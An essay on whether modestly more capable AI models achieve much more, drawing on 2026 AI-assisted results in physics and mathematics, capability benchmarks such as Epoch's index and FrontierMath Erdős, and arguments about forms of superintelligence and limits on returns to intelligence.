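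Deutsch attached conditions to his agreement, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The machine would have to explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch thinks people show general intelligence through their own histories, above all by choosing what to care about. In his view, science begins when someone sees a problem, and a system that only turns prompts into output has skipped that step.

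These conditions exclude, for example, a machine that searched blindly through every possible set of equations until one passed every test, because it would have a correct theory but no story to tell about it. The conditions are also harder to check than the theory, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not those reasons guided it. Deutsch believes there is only one threshold and that humans are already above it, so in his view a machine that met the conditions would have joined them there without showing that it could understand anything people can't.

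### A theory written with GPT-6 Astra

On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, which many readers took as an attempt to use AI to solve quantum gravity. Chandrasekaran (2026) claims to have a quantum version of general relativity for four-dimensional spacetime without matter. He is the sole author, but he thanks GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, for its part in several of the calculations and proofs.

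Most attempts to quantise gravity start with the whole of space at one moment, but Chandrasekaran starts with the region between two events, such as two flashes of light, one after the other. The region consists of every point in space and time that a signal could pass through on its way from the first flash to the second. Its boundary consists of two light cones, the surfaces that light sweeps out as it leaves the first flash and as it converges on the second.

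In general relativity, the starting conditions of a region must satisfy equations called constraints. On a light cone, these can be solved one ray at a time. Chandrasekaran solves them there and uses the standard rules to turn the quantities that remain free into quantum ones. He then builds larger regions by joining small ones and summing over every possible state on the boundary between them.

He argues that these sums are always finite. If total probability stays the same over time, a general inequality puts a fixed limit on the sum over intermediate states. But this is true of any quantum theory that preserves total probability, so his proof depends on how well he has constructed the way his regions change with time.

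He also works through an example in which a pair of gravitons appears and vanishes. Apart from a constant factor, the result is

Σ e^(−2ik/s) / k², summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here k labels gravitons, with larger k meaning shorter wavelength, and s is proportional to 1/G. Because e^(−2ik/s) is a complex number of size 1, the terms shrink like 1/k² and their sum is finite. The usual method expands in powers of G before summing, which replaces e^(−2ik/s) with 1 − 2ik/s plus higher-order terms. The −2ik/s term then contributes a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The expansion is accurate only when k is much smaller than s, whereas the sum includes every k, so the infinity in this example comes from expanding before summing.

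The explanation is attractive, but Chandrasekaran's example doesn't establish that the infinity Goroff and Sagnotti found has the same cause. He chose the quantum state and phases himself, and the example is not the scattering process in which they found their infinity.

He uses the light rays as a clock. Gravitational waves distort the rays and lengthen the reading, so an upper limit on the reading also limits how many gravitons the region can contain. From this he argues that a region of limited size has only a finite number of independent states. He then claims to derive the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy, along with a small correction that matches one Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. He also claims to recover Einstein's equations, with their first quantum corrections, at low energies.

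Chandrasekaran acknowledges that the theory covers only empty spacetime. His argument that the region has any allowed states relies on an estimate that he calls heuristic in a footnote. In another footnote, he leaves for later the question of whether different choices in building the theory lead to the same physics. Xataka adds that the paper offers nothing anyone can currently measure.

### Who did what

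Chandrasekaran describes months of back-and-forth work with GPT-6 Astra, amounting to about 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words, although models often process the same text many times. Faisal (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that Chandrasekaran does not identify which steps came from the model.

He described the division of labour more clearly for an earlier project, on what happens to information that falls into a black hole. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), he said in a talk in October that the scientist's tasks were to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge whether the answers matter. The AI agents developed calculations, explored alternatives and revised arguments. He added that human judgement is necessary to tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant. If he worked the same way on quantum gravity,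 the project would not meet Deutsch's conditions even if the theory were correct, because a person chose the problem.

The paper lists only Chandrasekaran's Stanford affiliation, but he also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to Faisal. OpenAI supplied the computing power, and Altman publicly praised Chandrasekaran the day after the paper appeared. The company benefits if people believe its model helped solve a famous problem, which is a reason to give outside assessments more weight.

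### The first responses

The most detailed early criticism came from Oppenheim, who calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He thinks the classical part, which solves the constraints on light cones, looks sound. His main objections are to the step from there to a quantum theory. The order of multiplication can matter in quantum theory, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum ones. There are also different ways to solve the constraints, and he expects the quantum theory to depend on the choice. Many physicists would impose the constraints after moving to quantum theory, which may give yet another answer, and he says Chandrasekaran doesn't check this.

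Oppenheim proposes three tests for any candidate theory and thinks the paper fails all of them. First, a theory should yield the entropy of a black hole by counting the black hole's internal states. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran uses an older indirect argument instead, and that Chandrasekaran's proof that the number of states is finite assumes what it is meant to prove. Second, a theory should have the central symmetry of general relativity, which is that the physics doesn't depend on how the points of spacetime are labeled. Oppenheim says the paper takes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. Third, a theory should turn into general relativity at large scales, but Oppenheim says the paper's argument for this relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that governs change in time, which Chandrasekaran never constructs. If Oppenheim is right about the Hamiltonian,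 the general proof of finiteness is also in doubt, since it too depends on how states change with time.

Oppenheim read the paper himself and also had a group of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude assess it. They listed 21 known obstacles to this approach and judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, assumed six away and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim says he hasn't checked every detail of their work, so the count deserves less weight than his own three objections. He also has a rival theory, in which gravity should not be quantised. That might make him quicker to find fault, but other specialists can check each objection without sharing his views.

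Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of string theory, was harsher. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that he called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI. He said he had looked through thousands of papers making similar claims about quantum gravity and that none had been confirmed. In an earlier blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he had accused OpenAI of misleading the public about another piece of AI-assisted physics.

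The record of failures Woit cites is a good reason to expect this paper to fail too, but it doesn't show a specific error in it. That record is also partly due to a lack of data, because nobody has been able to do the experiments needed to confirm even a good theory of quantum gravity in the usual sense.

Two other physicists quoted by Rzeczpospolita disagree about how much the paper adds. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, says it contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with ideas others have already published. Nirmalya Kajuri calls it an interesting project and says this much work would have taken years before AI. He suggests waiting to see where another 400 million tokens lead.

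The paper had not been peer reviewed by 28 November, and checking it will be slow. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, but Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing comparable. A computer could check whether Chandrasekaran's equations follow from his assumptions, but not whether the assumptions describe gravity. If AI makes it much easier to write candidate theories, physicists will have more of them to assess but no more evidence for choosing between them. Even if every proof in the paper is correct, its theory will be one more candidate alongside string theory and loop quantum gravity until someone finds a measurement for which they predict different results.

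## What successive AI systems show

Researchers can give an older and a newer AI model the same problem, tools and budget, and neither has access to the other's attempt. This is close to giving a physicist a slightly better brain and setting her the same problem again, which nobody can do. Developers also release new models every few months, so there are many small steps to study, whereas only one species has gone from ape to human. To use these steps as evidence, researchers have to measure how far apart two models are in general ability and then see which problems each can solve.

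### How large the steps are

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Interpreting ECI* explains that many tests are needed because any single one stops distinguishing between the leading models within one to three years, as they approach full marks. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method rates models and tests together. A model is rated as more capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test is rated as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. This allows Epoch to compare two models that never took the same test.

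For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve, which has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's position on the index, D is the position at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a is the steepness of the curve. When the curve is steep, Epoch AI remarks, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". Suppose scores on a test climb from 10 to 90 per cent over ten points of the index. A gain of three points then lifts a model from 50 per cent to 79. If the same climb takes forty points, the model reaches only 58 per cent. At the bottom of the steep curve, three points raise a score from 1 per cent to 3.6, so the better model solves more than three times as many problems but still fails nearly all of them.

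On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 and estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, leading models released three months apart differ by three or four points.

A step of this size can make a clear difference. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 nano, at 138.8 points, solved 8 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, solved 19 per cent. But Epoch calculates the index from scores like these, so it is partly circular to use them as evidence that a small gain on the index brings a large gain in results. A point on the index is also not a fixed amount of ability, which is why *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an internet forum, compares the index with IQ.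 Unsolved problems make a better test, because Epoch did not use them to set the scale and no model can have learned the answers.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting for a test called FrontierMath Erdős. The solution to each had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal. One problem concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

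Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from five models given one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers. To succeed, a model had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, which a separate program checked. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

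Further attempts suggest that Astra's lead of two problems to none wasn't luck, though that result alone could easily have been. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. If each of the four other models had had an even chance of solving each problem, they would all have failed both only about once in 256 times. This is good evidence that, with resources fixed, a fairly small increase in capacity can let a model reliably solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

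The result also depends on the budget. Astra's two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247, so with a limit of $200 it would have scored zero like the others. With larger budgets and some changes to the setup, it solved three more problems, one by disproving the conjecture about sums, in attempts that cost between $363 and $1,384. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts together, about eleven times the cost of the official run, and Astra still solved only five of the 68.

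The need to write proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model might find the right argument but spend its whole budget before it finishes the Lean version.

By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That is fast progress on problems that were all open in August, but the count combines results from different systems and budgets, so it can't show how much of the progress came from greater capacity.

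### A problem a month apart

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten well-known problems in mathematics and computer science. One problem, which the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for years, concerns games for two players who cannot talk to each other. A referee asks each player a question, and they win if their answers fit together correctly. Suppose the best strategy wins 90 per cent of the time. If they play 100 separate games, their chance of winning them all is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if the referee asks all 100 pairs of questions at once, each player can consider all 100 of their own questions when choosing each answer, which may improve their chances. The problem was to show that their chance of winning every game still falls exponentially with the number of games, even if they share entangled particles.

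In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance falls, but only at a slower, polynomial rate. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he gave the remaining problem to GPT-5.5 about a month before the announcement, and that it made little progress. Astra's proof builds on his own paper with techniques that he thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably know.

This is close to the comparison we want, because two models from the same company tried the same problem, but it is informal. Yuen does not report how he prompted GPT-5.5 or how long he let it work, and OpenAI's researchers may have run Astra with more skill or more computing power.

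His reaction also shows that finding a proof is different from understanding it. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, since OpenAI said it had a Lean version, and he thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he still didn't know why anyone would have thought of the approach or what else it might prove, and asking ChatGPT for an hour didn't help much.

### What else changes between models

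*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several reasons why announcements of this kind are weak evidence about what models can do, most of them from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't disclose the cost, and outsiders can't tell how much human experts helped. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody gives the same problems to different models, so an older model might already have been able to solve them.

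One of Astra's ten results answered a long-standing question in mathematics, whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations, such as the symmetries of a shape, that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as we like. Astra constructed a group that isn't sofic. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, used through their ordinary chat interfaces, then also proved that such groups exist. He concludes that often the only obstacle is that nobody has asked the right question.

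The older models had some help, because by then the people asking knew that such a group exists. A mathematician who doesn't know this may spend years trying to prove that no such group exists. Still, if Sol could find a proof with that hint, Astra's advance on this problem owed less to extra capacity than it first seemed.

The cost of a discovery also depends on which attempts one counts. OpenAI estimated that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at Sol's prices. One of its researchers, Noam Brown, said they had also tried other major problems without success, but the estimate excludes those attempts. If Epoch counted only Astra's cheapest successful attempt at each of the five Erdős problems, the total would be about $1,600 instead of more than $220,000.

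The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the information available to the model. The change of software therefore added 37 percentage points without changing the model, slightly more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

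The order of the models also depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the Erdős problems, but it beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, replaces Epoch's single number with scores for four separate abilities, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI models. A model three points ahead on Epoch's index may be much further ahead in mathematics and behind in something else. If so, the newer model's improvement in the ability that matters for a given problem may be larger than the index indicates, and less steep returns to ability would be enough to explain why it succeeds.

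### Two Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved one. Since then, AI companies or their staff have claimed to have solved two more. The evidence for the two claims differs.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that it can. In the system's example, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid initially at rest into a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*. OpenAI says this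 proves statements C and D in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. Both statements allow an outside force, so the example would qualify as a solution, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down this way without one.

OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof in writing and in Lean, and said it would not claim the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported in the same week that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the problems that AI agents have solved,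 but cited only OpenAI's own paper. Others can check the published proof, but the support for it still comes mainly from OpenAI.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that every zero, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest.

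Outsiders checked this proof within a day. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, declared "full confidence" that it is correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran it through several independently written checking programs, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. They also had to check that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis itself and not an easier statement, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement matches the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers one family of generalizations of the Riemann hypothesis.

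The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly proved, but nobody yet fully understands why it is true. Alpöge himself says he has not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

We can learn little from either case about how much difference a small increase in capacity makes. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of its system on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, equivalent to one copy working nonstop for a century. The copies produced about 130 billion tokens. Nobody has reported what an earlier model would do with the same resources. For the Riemann hypothesis, IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude Alpöge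 used. He steered the work towards a promising approach over some months, and it generated more than 250,000 pages.

People also chose both problems, and a rumour influenced one of the choices. OpenAI said it began work on its problem after hearing that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related one, but they had solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity.

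The Riemann proof needed no new observations and builds only on mathematics that was already in Mathlib. Human mathematicians had access to all of it, so they needed a better idea, a longer search or both. When very able people fail at a problem for a long time, that does not show that they lack the evidence to solve it, although in physics they may.

### Two results in particle physics

Physicists first used AI for original calculations on more modest questions. Gluons carry the strong force, and each has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. Physicists had a standard argument that, in the simplest approximation, gluons cannot scatter if exactly one has minus helicity and the rest have plus. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that the argument fails when the particles'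 momenta line up in a special way. This requires either complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so experiments will not detect it, but theorists use such cases to look for hidden structure in the equations.

The general formulas the physicists obtained quickly became complicated as the number of gluons grew, with 32 terms for six gluons. For one kind of decay, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a simple formula that works for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The physicists, some of whom work for OpenAI, had chosen the question. They checked the answer by hand, using an established method of calculation and several conditions that any correct formula must satisfy.

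In October, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) addressed a larger problem. The Standard Model describes every known particle and force except gravity, but physicists have never had a complete definition of it. For the strong force, they can replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, or lattice, on which every quantity is well defined. The weak force is harder because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Attempts to put such a theory on a lattice tend to lose either this distinction or a symmetry that the theory needs. Martin Lüscher solved the problem for a simpler class of theories in the 1990s. Craig's paper extends Lüscher's method to a class that includes the Standard Model, by comparing the particles' equations on finer and finer lattices.

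Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also works at OpenAI, chose the problem and proposed the strategy. He revised the strategy several times with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the final proof. When Craig got stuck, Astra suggested a better way to keep the quantities in the calculation from becoming infinite, according to the Bengali-language magazine Bigganchinta. Astra therefore contributed at least one idea as well as a lot of calculation.

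Two specialists in the field, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, questioned the work throughout. Astra also wrote a Lean version of the mathematics, which passed its checks. But other AI agents reviewed whether the Lean statements match those in the paper's mathematical companion, so the match is less well established than the corresponding one for the Riemann hypothesis. Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition. Nobody has shown that it gives a sensible theory as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero, and he considers it more a matter of principle than a practical way to calculate.

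### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra and colleagues gave five AI agents the same 50 problems from current theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers, usually by changing something in a calculation they had already published. One problem was to find the four-dimensional counterpart of a paper's result about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. A leading expert could typically solve a problem in about a day, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. Each agent had one attempt, and a program compared its numerical answers with the specialists'.

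| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Tokens used with web search | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 37 million | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 211 million | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 607 million | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 1,026 million | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 972 million | $180 for both runs together |

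At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers agreed with Astra's. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved that one either.

DeepSeek used about 27 times as many tokens as Astra but solved little more than half as many problems. On this kind of work, using more tokens did not make up for lower capacity, although DeepSeek's tokens were so cheap that its run cost a third as much as Astra's. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. Gemini and GLM both applied the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional problem without changing them. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through to the later answers.

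Chandra and colleagues warn that a single run leaves some room for chance, which may partly explain why GLM did better without the web. Some experts had also used AI tools when preparing their solutions, so the answers may have leaked. But neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between Astra's 49 and DeepSeek's 27.

The method for solving these problems already existed, so they did not require a new theory. Chandra and colleagues say that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves. They suggest that agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and at finding a simpler version that is still interesting. When asked to propose problems, agents tend to concentrate on details that a physicist would find dull. One of the organisers, Suvrat Raju, calls the missing ability "scientific taste", according to Sky News Arabia.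 The team acknowledges that these are unmeasured impressions from experience.

### Why mathematics has moved faster

A reliable checker makes repeated guessing useful. If a system has a 3 per cent chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and the proof checker Lean can identify a proof that works. Without a checker, users would have to search through 100 arguments, nearly all of them wrong. A small gain in capacity therefore matters more when a machine can check the results, because raising the chance of success per attempt from zero to 3 per cent is then enough to make finding a proof likely.

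Physicists have such a checker for only part of their work. As with the quantum gravity preprint, they cannot use Lean to check whether a theory's assumptions describe the world. They can also test a numerical answer against a known one, as in the 50 problems, but only if somebody has already worked out the correct answer.

A new theory needs an experimental test, and even checks without an experiment can be slow. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together. The models finished within hours, but people then spent weeks checking the calculations.

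## What follows for machines above human level

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but people still choose most of the problems. A machine could be better than people at every part of science because it thought faster, because it existed in more copies, or because it had ideas that people would not reach in any realistic time.

### Three forms of superintelligence

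Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* names three kinds of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes. A speed superintelligence can do what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but it need not be better than people at the tasks they can do.

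We can see what each form would add by comparing it with a large human institution that could spend centuries on one problem, such as an academy.

A mind a thousand times as fast as ours would do a century's thinking in about five weeks. The academy could do the same thinking in a century, so speed helps most when there is a deadline, as in an epidemic or a race against a rival. A fast mind could also follow a single line of thought for the equivalent of a thousand years, whereas the academy has to replace its members every few decades, and each newcomer must relearn what the last one knew. But a fast mind still could not hold more ideas together at once than we can. According to a mailing-list FAQ on superintelligence, speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human's.

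The academy is itself a collective intelligence, so a collective superintelligence would be a bigger or better organised version of it. Human organisations are hard to improve. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*, estimates that all efforts to improve them raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. A collective of machines could grow much faster, because copying a trained machine takes far less time than educating a physicist. Copies that shared a goal would also avoid many of the conflicts that slow human groups.

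In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of one machine, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Suppose a thousand physicists have worked on quantum gravity for ninety years, or 90,000 years of work in total. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much in a little over three days. But this assumes they can divide the work into a million parts. If each idea depended on the one before, extra copies would not help, and working ten times as fast would only shorten ninety years to nine.

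Human science may already show diminishing returns to adding more scientists. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation, since scientists can read only a small part of what others publish. Another reader, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thinks the easy problems are running out. He says that graphene experiments went from fairly simple measurements to building stacks of flawless sheets within a few years.

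The estimate is doubtful because people who list great advances may choose about the same number from every period, however much scientists discovered in it. If easy problems are running out, machines will face the same shortage, but if scientists can't keep up with one another's work, machines that share memories might largely avoid this. Copies of one machine may share its blind spots, so a million of them could have less varied ideas than a thousand physicists.

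Human researchers could not match a quality superintelligence by adding more people or taking more time. Bostrom suggests that some problems have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be verified separately, so a group cannot divide them up. They may also require concepts "too deep or too complicated" for people to discover or use. He speculates that philosophy is a subject of this kind, and compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If people can relate only four variables at once, a step that relates five and that nobody can simplify would be a small example of a problem too complicated for them. Nobody has identified a large example, but people might not recognise one.

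### What a single threshold would rule out

Someone who agrees with Deutsch that there is only one threshold can accept that speed and collective superintelligence are possible, because Deutsch allows that minds differ in speed and memory, and a collective has more of both. But Deutsch would deny that any mind could understand an explanation that people could not understand with unlimited time and equipment.

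*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues from physics, as Deutsch does, that an ordinary computer could in principle simulate any physical machine, though it might take exponentially longer. A superior machine could therefore solve problems faster, but it could not solve any that are impossible in principle for an ordinary computer.

This doesn't rule out quality superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because his definition concerns what people cannot do in practice. He and Deutsch could agree about everything such a machine would achieve in the next century, but they would disagree about whether people could ever understand its results.

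Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something better. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a mind of higher quality, so he thinks the three forms could eventually do the same things. The patient academy could also do these things if its members could build such a machine, though the machine would do the part they could not.

### From degrees of intelligence to superhuman achievement

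If intelligence comes in degrees, there is a simple argument that machines only slightly better than us would achieve much more:

1. Human intelligence is not the highest possible.
2. People can extend the methods that produce human-level machines so that they produce better ones.
3. Achievement continues to rise steeply with capacity above the human level.
4. So machines modestly above the human level would achieve much more than people do.

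There are good reasons to think human intelligence is not the maximum. According to *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, and signals can travel between them about two million times as fast. Computers can also be larger than brains. Griffiths adds that machines aren't limited by a human lifetime. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text, which would take a person over 5,000 years to say aloud. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence.

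Fast components don't make a machine intelligent, however. Computers were far faster than neurons for decades before they could hold a conversation. Griffiths argues that our limits also explain some of our strengths. Because people have little time and one brain each, they have to learn from few examples and break problems into manageable parts. He says a machine that needs thousands of years' worth of text may lose its advantage in subjects with little data, such as particle physics and cosmology. Even so, nothing known about physics prevents a mind just like Einstein's from running faster and forgetting less, and if such a mind is possible, human intelligence falls short of the maximum.

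Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible. Neither is copying a brain into software, because a perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original, though it might run faster. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer. The wiki page *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* cites a list by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of other ways to extend a machine, such as editing it directly or giving it more computing power.

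Chalmers considers the possibility that people can build minds only up to their own level, but finds it implausible that the limit is exactly there. It might be nearby, because language models learn from human writing, and a system that only imitates its examples has no obvious way to become much better than the best of them. Developers can avoid this problem when a machine can test its own attempts. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, had the equivalent of many lifetimes of practice in simulated games. Proof checkers similarly let a machine test its attempts at mathematical proofs. It is less clear how to extend the method to judging which physical theory is worth pursuing, because nobody can score each attempt.

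The claim that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in achievement is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Chalmers points to the difference between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But Turing was far more able than the average person, so the comparison doesn't show what a small advantage can do. Other very able people also reached similar results at about the same time. Alonzo Church answered the same mathematical question slightly before Turing, and Emil Post independently described a very similar machine in 1936.

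Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can bring large returns. He says critics ignore this when they claim that machines will gain little because many problems become exponentially harder as the problems get larger. Such returns clearly exist on some tasks, as when a newer AI model reliably proves a theorem that its predecessor cannot. But the argument holds only if the returns continue above the human level and on tasks that matter.

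### Why returns might be flat

Amodei suggests asking what a task needs besides intelligence and whether that has run short. If it has, more intelligence adds little, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

Experiments may be the bottleneck, because cells grow at their own pace and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Data may also be missing, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Laws and habits limit what anyone can do without harming people or breaking rules. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later.

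Chaos makes it possible to calculate how quickly returns fall. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, the forecast remains useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days

where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that the user can accept. If d is 2, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. A better mind with the same measurements wouldn't gain even that, unless it also had a better model of the system.

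In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument, that the world is so unpredictable that greater intelligence brings only a limited advantage in long-term planning. This is plausible for a plan that has to run for years without changes. But planners can usually adjust as events unfold, and a slight advantage in each of many decisions can add up, as it does for a casino. The argument also has little bearing on quantum gravity, since the laws of physics don't change while physicists study them.

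Other critics argue that human power depends on more than the brain. In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation and that most of ours lies in our civilisation, including its language, books and tools. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives the extreme case of a mind with no way to communicate or act, which could not affect anyone, however intelligent it was. Even a well-connected mind might have to wait for people or machines to make the physical things its plans required.

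In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are more powerful than their distant ancestors because of technology, not better brains. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg use "techne" to mean the general ability to solve problems, including with tools. They argue that human techne has grown enormously while intelligence has hardly changed, and that techne varies more between people than intelligence does. They therefore expect machines to overtake human techne gradually.

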